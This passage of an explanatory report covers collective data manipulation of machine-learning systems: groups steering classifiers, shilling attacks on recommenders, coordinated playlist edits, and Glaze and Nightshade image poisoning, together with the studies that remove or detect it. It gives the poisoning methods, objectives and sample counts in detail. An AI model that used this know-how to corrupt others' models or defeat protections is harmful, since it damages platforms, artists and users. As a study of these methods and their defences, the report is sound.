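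Groups in this position compete because the model can rank only one skill first on each résumé, so their two success rates cannot add up to more than 100%. At equal size, one group did better, and the other needed nearly twice as many members to succeed. A third group with the same target as one of them strengthened that group and weakened the other.

Organisers could hardly predict this unless they knew which tokenizer the firm used. The helpful result in the first row is no easier to predict. Karan and colleagues suggest it arose because the unaltered résumés already contained those symbols, but that does not explain why a second group would help.

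They also tested groups of 10, 20 and 50 people on a film recommender. Each group picked ten films and changed its members' ratings of them to the highest or lowest mark. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, as did two that demoted different films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though the researchers had drawn them from users with very different tastes. Group size mattered more than how alike the members were. Groups of only similar people were worse at demoting films than mixed groups, so Ostrom's finding about uniform groups may not apply to influence through data.

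The interference was weaker in a much simpler model that predicted people's incomes. But the groups had less influence on that model in the first place.

### Guarantees for several groups

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the guarantee for a single group to any number of groups. Against an optimal classifier, a group with a share α of the data that can change labels has a success rate of at least

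1 − ξ · Δ · (1 − A)/α − v · (A − α − B)/α

Here A is the combined share of all the groups, and B is the share of the other groups with the same target. The overlap, v, is an upper limit on how much of any other group's altered data looks like this group's marked items.

If 100 other freelancers use the same dash to get the tag "database administrator", v is 1 and the guarantee for the 200 web developers falls from 95% to 45%. This figure is pessimistic, because if both groups marked a similar mix of profiles, an optimal classifier would give nearly all of them the larger group's tag. If the 100 other freelancers also want the web-development tag, the penalty disappears, but the guarantee is still about 95%, almost no higher than it was for the original group alone.

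To use the formula, a group has to know the size of every other group, its target and how far its mark overlaps with their own. Rival organisers are unlikely to share all this. In their 2026 framework, Battiloro and colleagues therefore worked out what a group can calculate from its own data with less information:

- The platform or a trusted third party may publish the combined effect of all the other groups on a given mark, without revealing what each group did. This gives the most precise guarantee.
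- A group may know only what kinds of changes the others might make. It can then use an average over the possibilities, but the result is an estimate and may be too optimistic.
- A group may know only the maximum combined size of the others. It then has to assume that all of them are opponents, which gives a safe but often very low figure.

The newer framework also accounts correctly for allied groups. Four equal groups that plant the same mark for the same target are as strong as one group four times the size, apart from a margin for sampling error. If their marks are unrelated, each group has only its own strength. If they use the same mark for different targets, the framework gives none of them a guarantee.

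Battiloro and colleagues illustrated this with invented records for a city that uses a classifier to choose between measures such as planting trees and opening cooling centres. They simulated four neighbourhood groups that together controlled 40% of 500,000 records and used the same mark. When the groups were of similar size and wanted the same measure, their average guaranteed success was 97%, but it was close to zero when they wanted different measures.

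These guarantees require very large groups. In one simulation with two groups and two million records, a group needed between 31,000 and 36,000 records to guarantee a success rate of just 10%.

The researchers also trained classifiers on artificial data and on US Census data, with two groups that together controlled 30% of the records. With gradient-boosted trees, results never fell below the guarantee in 60 tests. With logistic regression, a simpler type of classifier, they fell below it in two. In 17 of the 60 set-ups, however, the guarantee was so low that no result could have fallen below it. None of these tests involved real groups, which might also have lied to each other about their plans.

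### Groups that cannot reach the training data

Some groups cannot influence training because the firm has finished its model or uses data from elsewhere. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) designed a method for such groups in *Test-Time Collective Action*. Their example is a photo-sharing site whose classifier mislabels some users' pictures more often than others', so those pictures rarely appear in searches.

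The members submit public images to the classifier, pool its answers, and train their own imitation of it on those answers. For each category that the site handles badly, they use the imitation to compute one perturbation, a small change to an image that people barely notice. Members add it to their own photographs of that category before uploading them. The perturbation pushes the classifier towards the correct answer but doesn't change the model, so this is not data poisoning.

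Bhange and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, with 1,000 simulated users from the ten categories that the classifier handled worst. When the users pooled 22,000 queries, the classifier labelled about 83% of their pictures correctly. When each user searched alone for a fix for their own picture, accuracy was 97.9%, but this took 2.3 million queries in total. People with enough queries may therefore prefer to act alone.

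Free riding does less harm when people share perturbations than it does on DoorDash. A courier who accepts a $4 order undermines the others' refusal, whereas someone who copies a finished perturbation takes nothing from the people who made it. A few contributors can also be enough. When each person could make only 100 queries, five people who pooled theirs achieved slightly better results for all 1,000 users than the users achieved separately. When individuals used a more efficient method and could make 500 queries each, the group needed 37 contributors.

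The perturbations work only while the site keeps the same model, and the method assumes that the site reveals the probability its model assigns to each category. A site can defend itself by making its classifier less sensitive to small changes. In the tests, this reduced the benefit of the perturbations but made the classifier less accurate for the users it already served worst.

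## Recommendation systems: fake profiles, fan campaigns and reordered playlists

Groups that target a classifier often can't change the labels, but a recommendation system gets nearly all its data from its users' ratings, purchases, plays and playlists. A fan club can therefore alter the data, and so can a dishonest seller using fake profiles, which is the case researchers studied first.

### How two fake users move a recommendation

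Collaborative filtering, the classic recommendation method, assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Suppose a film site has four real users. All have rated three films, and everyone except Ana has also rated a fourth, *Moth*.

| User | *Harbour* | *Orchard* | *Comet* | *Moth* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
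| Fake 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The site predicts Ana's rating of *Moth* by averaging the ratings of the three people most like her who have rated it. It measures likeness by adding up the differences between each person's ratings and hers on the other films. Before the fakes arrive, only Ben, Cleo and Dev have rated *Moth*, so the prediction is 2.

The producer of *Moth*, who doesn't need to know about Ana, then creates two fake users who give every other film roughly its average rating and give *Moth* a 5. Each fake user's ratings differ from Ana's by a total of 2 points, compared with 1 for Ben, 3 for Cleo and 6 for Dev. The fake users therefore replace Cleo and Dev among Ana's three nearest neighbours, and the prediction rises to 4.

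This is a shilling attack. *Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) described an early one, and *Collaborative recommendation* (O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues, 2004) analysed how well recommendation systems withstand false ratings. The group's fake users could raise or lower an item's predicted ratings. The group later found in *Recommender Systems* (2005) that an attacker can succeed with little knowledge of the items or of how people rate them.

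Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, measured what users would see. They worked with ratings from MovieLens, a film site that their research group ran, and tested a more refined version of the rule above:

predicted rating = the user's own average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] / Σ similarity

The sums run over the 20 most similar users who have rated the film. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for people who rate everything generously. Because each prediction uses only 20 neighbours, a few dozen fake profiles can outweigh thousands of honest users if they get into enough neighbourhoods.

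Lam and Riedl chose 22 target films, from unreleased ones to old favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to the 7,463 real ones. The most effective fakes gave the target films top marks and rated every other film close to its average. Adding 100 of them raised predicted ratings for the target films by 1.3 points on a five-point scale. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list.

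The hundred fake users were only 1.3% of the total but supplied about a quarter of all ratings, because each rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. A hundred real fans who each added a single rating could expect a much smaller effect.

The effect of the fake users depended heavily on the algorithm. An item-based system predicts Ana's rating of *Moth* from her ratings of similar films. Fake users can change which films the system treats as similar, but they can't change Ana's own ratings. This is probably why the same 100 fakes raised predictions by only 0.47 points in this system. Even after the strongest promotion, the average top 40 contained less than one target film. One attempt to make the films appear less often, using fakes that rated randomly, made them appear more than three times as often. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* finds that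 nearest-neighbour methods are highly susceptible to manipulation and introduces alternatives that resist it better.

An operator could easily overlook this damage. The fakes distorted 22 films out of thousands, so the system's average error rose by at most 0.023 points in any test. The damage could also spread through honest users. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the recommender's predictions, so a false prediction may produce real ratings that support it.

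### Amazon's list of related books

In December 2002, someone appears to have altered the recommendations on Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, a new book by the American television evangelist Pat Robertson. The page's list of items that customers who shopped for the book had also shopped for included a sex manual for men. Amazon's software compiled such lists automatically from what visitors viewed and bought, according to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which relayed a report by the technology site CNET.

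Amazon deleted the link and investigated. Its spokeswoman said the result did not come from "hundreds of customers going to the same items". Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* concluded that hackers had tampered with the recommendations, and reported that the hackers had moved to another part of the page, where customers could post their own suggestions.

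The case shows that a commercial recommender's output changed, which settles one question on the evidence ladder. The others are harder to answer because neither report identifies who was responsible or what they did, though Amazon ruled out ordinary shopping by hundreds of people. It could have been a collective, such as a few friends visiting the two pages in turn, or one person who wrote a program to do it.

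The list was item-based, the type that held up better in Lam and Riedl's experiment. But a new book has few visitors, so a few more visits may be enough to change the list. Lam and Riedl mention at least two occasions when Amazon found people abusing its recommendations.

### One song in every playlist

Fans who add a song to their own playlists are real customers with real histories. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated how a group of such fans could help a new artist. In their unaltered data, 80% of recommendations went to 10% of artists, so new artists had a reason to look for help outside the platforms.

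They used a public version of a model for continuing playlists that the streaming company Deezer had deployed to all its users. The model represents each song s as a list of numbers, h_s, and combines the songs already in a playlist p, taking their order into account, into another list, h_p. A song's score is the inner product of the two lists, which is high when they point in similar directions. The system recommends the K songs with the highest scores. During training, the model receives the beginning of a playlist and learns to give high scores to the songs that came next.

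The training data came from a competitor, Spotify, whose Million Playlist Dataset contains a million playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017, with an average of 66 songs each. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained the model on 980,000 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. They treated each playlist as one user and drew random collectives of 10 to about 20,000 playlists, or 0.001% to 2% of the data. Every member inserted the same new song once.

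Success, S(α), is the probability that the system recommends the song for a randomly chosen playlist outside the collective. Amplification compares the gain in success with the group's share of the data, α:

Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

The song was new, so S(0) was 0. An amplification of 1 means that a group with 0.1% of the playlists gets its song recommended for 0.1% of strangers' playlists. These were the average results for smaller groups:

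| Where members put the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first, second, fourth or sixth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always eighth | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| At a random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Right after the rarest song in the playlist | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

The highest amplification was about 25. The paper's introduction gives this figure for a group with as few as 60 playlists, but its results section gives it for 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists. At that size, the model recommended the new song 40 times as often as an average song with the same number of occurrences. This figure is higher than 25 because the model recommends most rare songs less often than their share of the data would suggest.

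Both multiples amount to a small absolute gain. With 0.025% of the playlists and an amplification of 25, the system recommends the song for 0.6% of playlists, or about one in 160. That could matter a great deal to an unknown musician but would make little difference to a star.

### Why the position matters

A recommendation list includes only the top K songs, so the song in place K + 1 is left out however small the difference in score. Data that raises a song's score but leaves it just short of the list therefore does not get it recommended.

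Suppose a system recommends a song after a particular sequence of songs only once it has followed that sequence 50 times. If 200 fans each insert a new song after a different, unrelated sequence, the system won't recommend it after any of them. If the fans instead choose four sequences and 50 of them insert the song after each one, the system can recommend it after all four.

No two fans have identical playlists, so the group needs a way to find similar places to insert the new song. One of the two strategies puts it directly before a popular song. Members count the songs in their combined playlists, take the most common, and insert the new song before it wherever it occurs. They then repeat this with the remaining playlists. The model tends to treat the sequences of songs that lead up to the same hit as similar, so the members' edits reinforce each other. This strategy begins to work at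 about 0.1% of the data. At 2% it reaches an amplification of about 10, and the system recommends the song for roughly one playlist in five.

The other strategy is to place the new song where it has little competition. Nearly half of the tracks in the dataset occur only once. If a member has one of these in a playlist and puts the new song right after it, the new song is the only evidence the model has about what follows that track. One edit can then be enough to pass the cut-off. Strangers' playlists will almost never contain the same rare track, so the new song is presumably recommended to them because the model treats similar songs alike. The experiments do not examine this step separately.

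Placing the song at a fixed position has neither advantage. If it comes first, no song precedes it, so the model can't learn which songs to recommend it after. If it comes fourth, the three songs before it vary between playlists and already have many well-established successors. Random placement does somewhat better in larger groups, perhaps because some of the insertions land beside a suitable song.

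Group members who want to use popular songs can identify them by pooling their own playlists, but to use rare songs they need to know which ones are rare across the whole platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated this from the stream counts that Spotify displayed publicly in 2024. Although the playlists were at least seven years older than the counts, a group with 1% of the data achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% achieved about 50%.

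Neither strategy requires knowledge of the model's parameters. Placing a song after rare ones also worked under five other training configurations, but it had almost no effect when the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data. This fits Hardt and colleagues' finding that a well-trained classifier is easier to steer than a poorly trained one.

### What the playlists cost other people

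Every recommendation of the new song displaces another song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that in fewer than 15% of cases the listener would have wanted the displaced song, judging by how the playlist actually continued. They give this figure for collectives with more than 3% of the data, although the largest collective they list has 2%.

No particular rival lost out either. With a collective of 1%, the lost places were spread across songs of all levels of popularity. The hits that members had used as markers kept their recommendations, as did the rare tracks. The recommendations that members received were as accurate as before.

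These are averages for one song and one group. If a thousand fan clubs each did the same for a different song, they would compete for the same places, and the losses might no longer be negligible. The study leaves such competition to future research.

The researchers simulated the members by editing randomly selected playlists in an old dataset, so no real fans took part. Real fans of one artist probably have similar tastes, which could make their playlists easier to coordinate or could confine the song to listeners who would have found it anyway. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner suggest an app that would tell fans where to put a song, but did not build one. As an illustration, they also calculate that an amplification of 25 could turn $40 of royalties into $1,000. This assumes that streams grow in proportion to recommendations, but listeners can skip a recommended song.

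### What organised fans do

Real fan clubs, by contrast, have plenty of members but no access to the model. In *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues followed 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs between 2021 and 2023. The clubs' social media accounts had from 100,000 to more than a million followers. Two of the researchers took part, spending one or two hours each weekday liking, reposting and commenting, and the organisers sometimes adopted their suggestions. This gave the researchers unusual access but made them somewhat less detached from their subject.

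The organisers estimated that about 10% of a club's followers join in simple daily tasks, 3% to 5% in complicated ones, and up to 20% when there is a new album or an important award. In a club with 500,000 followers, 50,000 people would therefore take part on an ordinary day, more than twice the largest collective in the playlist simulation. However, the share of playlists a group controls matters more than its headcount, and 50,000 fans with one playlist each would control 0.05% of the playlists on a platform with 100 million.

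Organisers work hard to make participation easy. They publish illustrated instructions because many fans won't sit through a video. One organiser schedules her appeals for the morning, when fans are at work and can leave a video playing on a computer. Organisers also use guilt, describing an idol who has struggled for years, has no powerful backers and will fail if the fans abandon him. Some clubs consider a fan's record of online work when they hand out benefits such as early access to concert tickets, which gives free riders a reason to contribute.

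Organisers sometimes want fewer participants. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, fans try to lift favourable comments by replying to them in long chains. Organisers believe this works for accounts with a certain status but backfires for others, because Weibo may classify those accounts as bots and push their comments to the bottom. Fan clubs for Korean pop stars, which are smaller and easier to manage in China, let only qualified members take part, while the larger clubs for Chinese celebrities tell everyone not to try.

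Fans know much less about the algorithms than about each other. One organiser received a tip from an employee of Weibo's parent company about how topics begin to trend. Her group followed it, their topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the new method worked. But she didn't compare it with a similar topic that the group hadn't promoted, so it might have trended anyway. According to another rumour, a video on the site Bilibili needed 100,000 plays in 24 hours to reach the trending list, but fans found videos that had made the list with fewer plays and others that had missed it with more.

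### Charts, counts and models

Fans often alter counts or charts. A chart adds up plays or votes according to a rule, so more plays mean a higher place even if no model has learned anything. A recommender changes only if it learns something new from those plays or votes. The organisers make a similar distinction, regarding sales and votes as easy to raise by repetition and the recommendation of posts as much harder to influence.

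| Campaign | Effect on a count or chart | Effect on a recommendation model |
|---|---|---|
| Muted plays on Melon, a South Korean music service | Raised songs in the chart, until Melon stopped counting such plays in 2023 | Not measured |
| Mass posting about celebrities on Weibo | Filled the trending list, until Weibo moved entertainment to a separate list in December 2020 | Not measured |
| Repeated advance reservations for a television drama starring the Chinese actor Xiao Zhan | Each extra reservation adds one to the public total | Not measured |
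| Likes and complete viewings on TikTok | Raise the public totals | Fans believe that TikTok recommends the videos more often; not measured |

The evidence that fan campaigns on Melon and Weibo affected the charts is fairly strong, since a company has little reason to change its rules over activity that has no effect. Xiao and colleagues report an estimate that the muted plays generated $33.2 million in revenue in 2022, but they give no comparable evidence about recommendations. A song that climbs a chart will also attract curious listeners, whose genuine plays may then influence the recommender. An outsider who saw the song recommended more often could not tell whether the campaign had affected the recommender directly or through these new listeners.

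Neither study shows a campaign changing a model. The playlist experiment changed a model without a campaign, and the fan study documents campaigns but does not measure their effect on any model.

### Are these fans attackers?

In security research, Mobasher and colleagues, quoted in *Attacking recommender systems* (2007), describe an attack as a set of profiles, each with biased ratings and a "fictitious user identity". This definition would exclude most fans, since a fan who edits her own playlist has no fictitious identity. Lam and Riedl define shills more broadly, as people or programs whose false opinions are meant to mislead others. By that definition, a real fan who leaves a song playing on mute all night is a shill, because she supplies false evidence that she was listening.

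Baumann and Mendler-Dünner draw the line at the size of the edit. Their authenticity constraint requires that, for every original playlist p and its altered version p′,

Lev(p, p′) ≤ 1

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, so inserting one song into a playlist gives a distance of 1. The aim is to keep changes small enough that members still enjoy their playlists. Earlier attacks on such systems typically required larger changes.

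Allowing only one insertion per playlist usefully limits how much an edit disturbs the playlist, but it is an odd test of authenticity because it doesn't establish that the edit is sincere or that different people made the edits. It rules out a fan who adds two songs she loves, but allows a fan to add one she dislikes or a marketing agency to add one song to each of a thousand playlists it controls. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that individuals with many playlists could abuse the method.

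The researchers also acknowledge that stars could use the strategy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* presents it as a way to make recommendations fairer to emerging artists, but if everyone adopted it, the artists with the most fans would probably gain most. In the experiment, a newcomer with about 200 participating fans gets more recommendations per fan than a star with 20,000, but ends up in only about one playlist in 220, compared with one in five for the star.

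The platforms' rules mostly concern behaviour, whether or not the person behind it is real. Melon discards muted plays, even those of devoted customers. Bilibili counts only a few plays of a video per person per day. Weibo has repeatedly revised the formula that ranks comments. For the drama reservations, platforms generally allowed each user one identity, and fans responded by registering extra accounts. These fans were real people with fictitious identities, so the first definition would count them as attackers after all.

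None of these rules deals with a customer who adds one song to a playlist, which is an ordinary use of the feature. A platform could avoid judging her motives by capping each participant's influence, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. Resnick and Sami developed a defence of this kind that adjusts the limits over time and still makes good use of genuine ratings. It would restrain a seller with a handful of fake profiles, but a thousand fans who each stay within their limit would be much harder to restrain without also discounting the choices of a thousand strangers who simply like the song.

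## Art and music: altered images and recordings

Visual artists have less access to a model's training data than music fans do. An illustrator who posts a drawing of a fox on his website usually can't tell whether anyone has collected it. A stranger may also use it to train a model to draw foxes the way he does.

Researchers at the University of Chicago offer artists two free programs for altering their pictures. Glaze makes a model trained on the pictures learn the wrong style, while Nightshade makes it learn the wrong subject, for example that dogs look like cats. An artist can use Glaze without others' help, because an imitator needs that artist's own pictures. Nightshade makes more sense for a group, since it targets models that learn mostly from other people's pictures.

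### How a generator learns from captions

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified description of one with three parts. A feature extractor, Φ, turns a picture x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), that describes its shapes, colours, style and other features. A generator, G, turns the picture's caption s into another list, G(s), and training adjusts G to bring G(s) close to Φ(x). A decoder turns such lists back into pictures, so someone can type "a fox in the snow" and get an image.

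The generator therefore learns whatever the lists for pictures captioned "fox" have in common. Anyone who can change those lists without visibly changing the pictures can change what the generator learns.

A general image model can imitate the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski on request because public training sets contain many of his pictures with his name attached. To copy a less famous artist, an imitator can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further, on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and published it.

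A large dataset contains fairly few pictures of most things. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million images. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%). "Dragon" appeared with about 294,000 (0.049%). A group that wants to change what a model learns about dragons competes mainly with those pictures and with pictures of closely related things. To match 1% of the dragon pictures, it would need only about 3,000 images, compared with six million to match 1% of the whole dataset.

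The group still has a harder task than the freelancers who used a rare dash, because every unaltered picture of a dragon counteracts the altered ones.

### Glaze: hiding a style

Suppose the illustrator draws his foxes in thin ink lines. Glaze processes each drawing in three steps:

1. It picks a target style, T, that the extractor represents quite differently from his own, such as a Van Gogh oil painting.
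2. It uses an existing style-transfer model to make a copy of the drawing in that style, Ω(x, T). The copy shows the same fox in the same place.
3. It searches for a small change to the drawing, δ, that brings the drawing's list of numbers as close as possible to the copy's.

In symbols, the third step is:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Dist is the distance between the two lists, and p limits the visible change, which the program measures with LPIPS, a formula that estimates how different two pictures look to people. Because the drawing and its copy differ mainly in style, the search uses nearly all of the permitted change to alter style. Older tools for blocking face recognition changed every feature at once, and Shan and colleagues found that these tools failed to stop imitation of art.

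The illustrator then posts the altered drawing, x + δ. His customers still see an ink drawing, but a model fine-tuned on a set of such drawings associates his name with a blend of ink drawing and Van Gogh's style.

To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned models on work by four living artists and 195 historical ones, and asked artists to judge the imitations. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, the 1,156 participants in the main survey rated the protection successful in about 93% of cases for historical artists and 94% for living ones, compared with between 4% and 5% for unaltered pictures. The judges also took quality into account, so a clumsy imitation could count as a success for Glaze even if its style was roughly right.

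An artist with years of work online can't withdraw the old pictures. But when only a quarter of the pictures used for imitation had been altered to protect the artist's style, judges still rated the protection successful in 87% of cases. An artist can control a far larger share of the relevant data than any collective on a job site or music service.

Shan and colleagues also uploaded protected pictures to Scenario, a commercial service that trains models on its customers' images. The judges rated the protection successful in about 92% of cases. This is unusually direct evidence about a commercial system, but the researchers chose the pictures and submitted them for training themselves.

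More than 92% of artists surveyed said they would post work with the standard level of alteration, and about a third said they would post it with alterations that anyone could see. Many already used watermarks or posted low-resolution copies.

### Nightshade: changing a subject

The crudest way to teach a model that dogs look like cats is to post pictures of cats with the caption "dog", and Shan and colleagues tried this first. With 500 such pictures in its training data, a model trained from scratch produced wrong images for the attacked concepts 77% of the time, as measured by an automatic classifier. With 1,000, the rate rose to 92%. But a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures.

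Nightshade starts with real photographs of dogs and accurate captions. It also has a public model generate typical pictures of cats, which serve as anchors. For each photograph x and anchor xᵃ, it then solves nearly the same problem as Glaze:

minimise D(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

F is the feature extractor of a public model and D is again a distance. The photograph still looks like a dog, but the list of numbers F produces for it resembles a cat's.

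A few such pictures can have a large effect because they all push the model's parameters towards a standard cat. Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, background and caption, so they push the parameters in somewhat different directions and partly cancel out. Each attack in the experiments had a single target concept. If half of a group used cats as the target for its dog pictures and the other half used cakes, the two sets would presumably interfere with each other, as those of rival collectives do.

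### What the Nightshade experiments found

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts, 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three public models that were already trained, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new images each. They generated 1,000 images per concept and counted how many a classifier assigned to something else. For unpoisoned models, the share was under 8%.

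The attack succeeded in 70–80% of cases with 50 altered pictures and in more than 84% with 200. It also worked when the attacker had prepared the pictures with a different model from the one under attack, succeeding in 72% to 90% of cases with 200 pictures. Further training on clean data reduced the damage slowly, and one model that had learned from 500 altered pictures still got 84% of the images wrong after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

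The damage spread to related concepts, so a user couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead of a dog. These are the shares of wrong images from Stable Diffusion XL, grouped by how far each concept's numerical representation lies from that of the poisoned one:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 altered pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
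| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The error rate in the last row is no higher than that of a clean model, so an attack on one concept left the great majority of others intact.

When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL got worse at drawing images in general and had trouble with even "a person". Its score for matching images to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, close to the 0.20 that random noise scores. Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago team, calls this "model implosion", according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*.

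### How many pictures a large model would take

The claim that a hundred altered pictures can poison a model trained on hundreds of millions needs a qualification, because Stable Diffusion XL was trained on the altered pictures in a later update of only 100,000 images. If dragons and related subjects were as common in that update as in LAION-Aesthetic, it contained about 100 unaltered pictures of them, so a hundred altered dragons would have made up about half of the new pictures of those subjects.

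The general collapse required even more altered images. If the researchers used the same update, 250 attacks of 100 images each added 25,000 altered images to 100,000 clean ones, making up a fifth of the total. Shan and colleagues say older attacks seemed impractical because they needed about that share.

Their model trained from scratch gives a better basis for an estimate. For that model, the number of altered pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures on the same subject, averaging 2% of that number. If this ratio held for a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, a group would need about 5,600 altered pictures for "fantasy", 12,500 for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". I extrapolated these figures from a model trained on a dataset 600 times smaller, so they could be badly wrong.

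A few thousand committed fantasy artists could produce 12,500 pictures of dragons, but they would have to do it deliberately, and a developer would have to collect nearly all of them.

### Removing the protection

Glaze's protection depends partly on how the imitator trains the model. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on pictures by five historical and five living artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures per artist and generated images for ten prompts. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared these images with imitations from a model trained on unprotected pictures. The workers would prefer the imitation of protected art about half the time if a tool had no effect,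 and almost never if it worked perfectly.

With Glaze, they preferred it in 30% of cases, although the researchers had not tried to remove the protection. They had only used a popular training script that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's own evaluation. They calculated that this evaluation implied a figure of at most 10%. Ben-Dov and colleagues similarly found that the influence of altered data on classifiers depends on the training method.

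Hönig and colleagues then cleaned the pictures with ready-made image-processing software before training. With the best method, the median figure across artists was at least 40% for each of the three tools. Results varied considerably between artists, who cannot check in advance how well a tool will protect their style. The researchers also let the imitator use four methods and keep the best result for each prompt, and these results beat the imitations of unprotected art. The comparison is uneven because the model trained on unprotected art had only one try, but a real forger could work this way.

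The two studies asked different people different questions, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Glaze's 93%. Glaze's judges were mostly artists, who rated whether the protection had succeeded. The Mechanical Turk workers only chose the better of two imitations, and they may have missed flaws that an artist would spot. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. I think the workers' judgement is more relevant to an artist's income, since a customer who can't see the flaws may buy the imitation.

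The Chicago team, which calls itself the Glaze Project, disputes some of this. The team tested the cleaning method and confirmed that it removed much of the protection in version 1 of Glaze and some in version 2.0. But it objected that cleaning often ruins faces, textures and high-contrast work, and released version 2.1 to resist the method better. The team had also criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, after running its code. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports several limitations, including that such cleaning works poorly on artists whose styles the base model has barely learned. Hönig and colleagues found no such weakness in their own best method, which scored 42% for historical artists and 44% for living ones.

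An update can't protect pictures that an imitator has already downloaded. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) likewise stresses that a defender gets only one chance to protect an image, while an attacker can wait for better software.

Hönig and colleagues conclude that the tools give artists a false sense of security. The Glaze Project replies that spam filters and virus scanners are useful despite their failures, and that artists know the protection may not last. Who is right depends on what the artist would do without the tool. An artist who has to post pictures to find work loses little by using Glaze, apart from some image quality, but one who posts her work only because she trusts Glaze may end up worse off than if she had kept it offline. Some artists are probably in the second position, since 53% of those in Glaze's survey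 who posted work online expected to remove some of it or post less.

### Detecting Nightshade

Nightshade's designers tested it against several general filters. One, which compares pictures with their captions, detected only 47% of the altered pictures, and discarding those reduced the attack's success by less than four percentage points. Replacing all captions with automatically generated ones reduced it by less than six points.

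A filter built to detect altered pictures did much better. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the publicly available tools to produce altered pictures and trained a detector on them. In their tests, it recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, only two or three of the 12,500 altered dragon pictures would get through. The Glaze Project has kept Glaze's code secret to make attacks harder, but this approach needs only the program's output.

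If a company uses such a detector to discard altered pictures, the artists will in effect have gone on a data strike, and they may be content with that. Shan and colleagues anticipated this and described Nightshade as a possible "do-not-train" filter. But LightShed can also remove the alteration, so a company could clean the pictures and train on them anyway. LightShed's first author, Hanna Foerster, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent.

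A developer would have to run the detector on millions or billions of images and retrain it when the tools change. That expense is part of what Nightshade's makers want. They describe the program as a way to make unauthorised scraping less attractive than paying for a licence.

### What the download figures show

Artists have adopted both programs in large numbers. Shan and colleagues reported more than 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023. An AFP report carried by TRT World before Nightshade's release put the figure at more than 1.6 million. According to VentureBeat, Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, in January 2024, by which time Glaze had reached 2.2 million. Zhao counted five million downloads of Glaze in its first 21 months, to about the end of 2024, and University of Chicago Magazine later put the total at almost seven million. Research in Germany's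 *Light in the darkness* (2025) gives more than 8.8 million for the two programs together. Nightshade accounts for a small part of this, with more than 1.6 million downloads according to DevX's *University of Chicago lab protects artists*.

Download counts don't measure how many artists use a program or how many pictures they alter with it. The same person may install it on two computers, or try it once and give up. Others use WebGlaze, an online version of Glaze that requires no download. Glaze sends no pictures or other data back to its makers, so they can't count the works it has altered.

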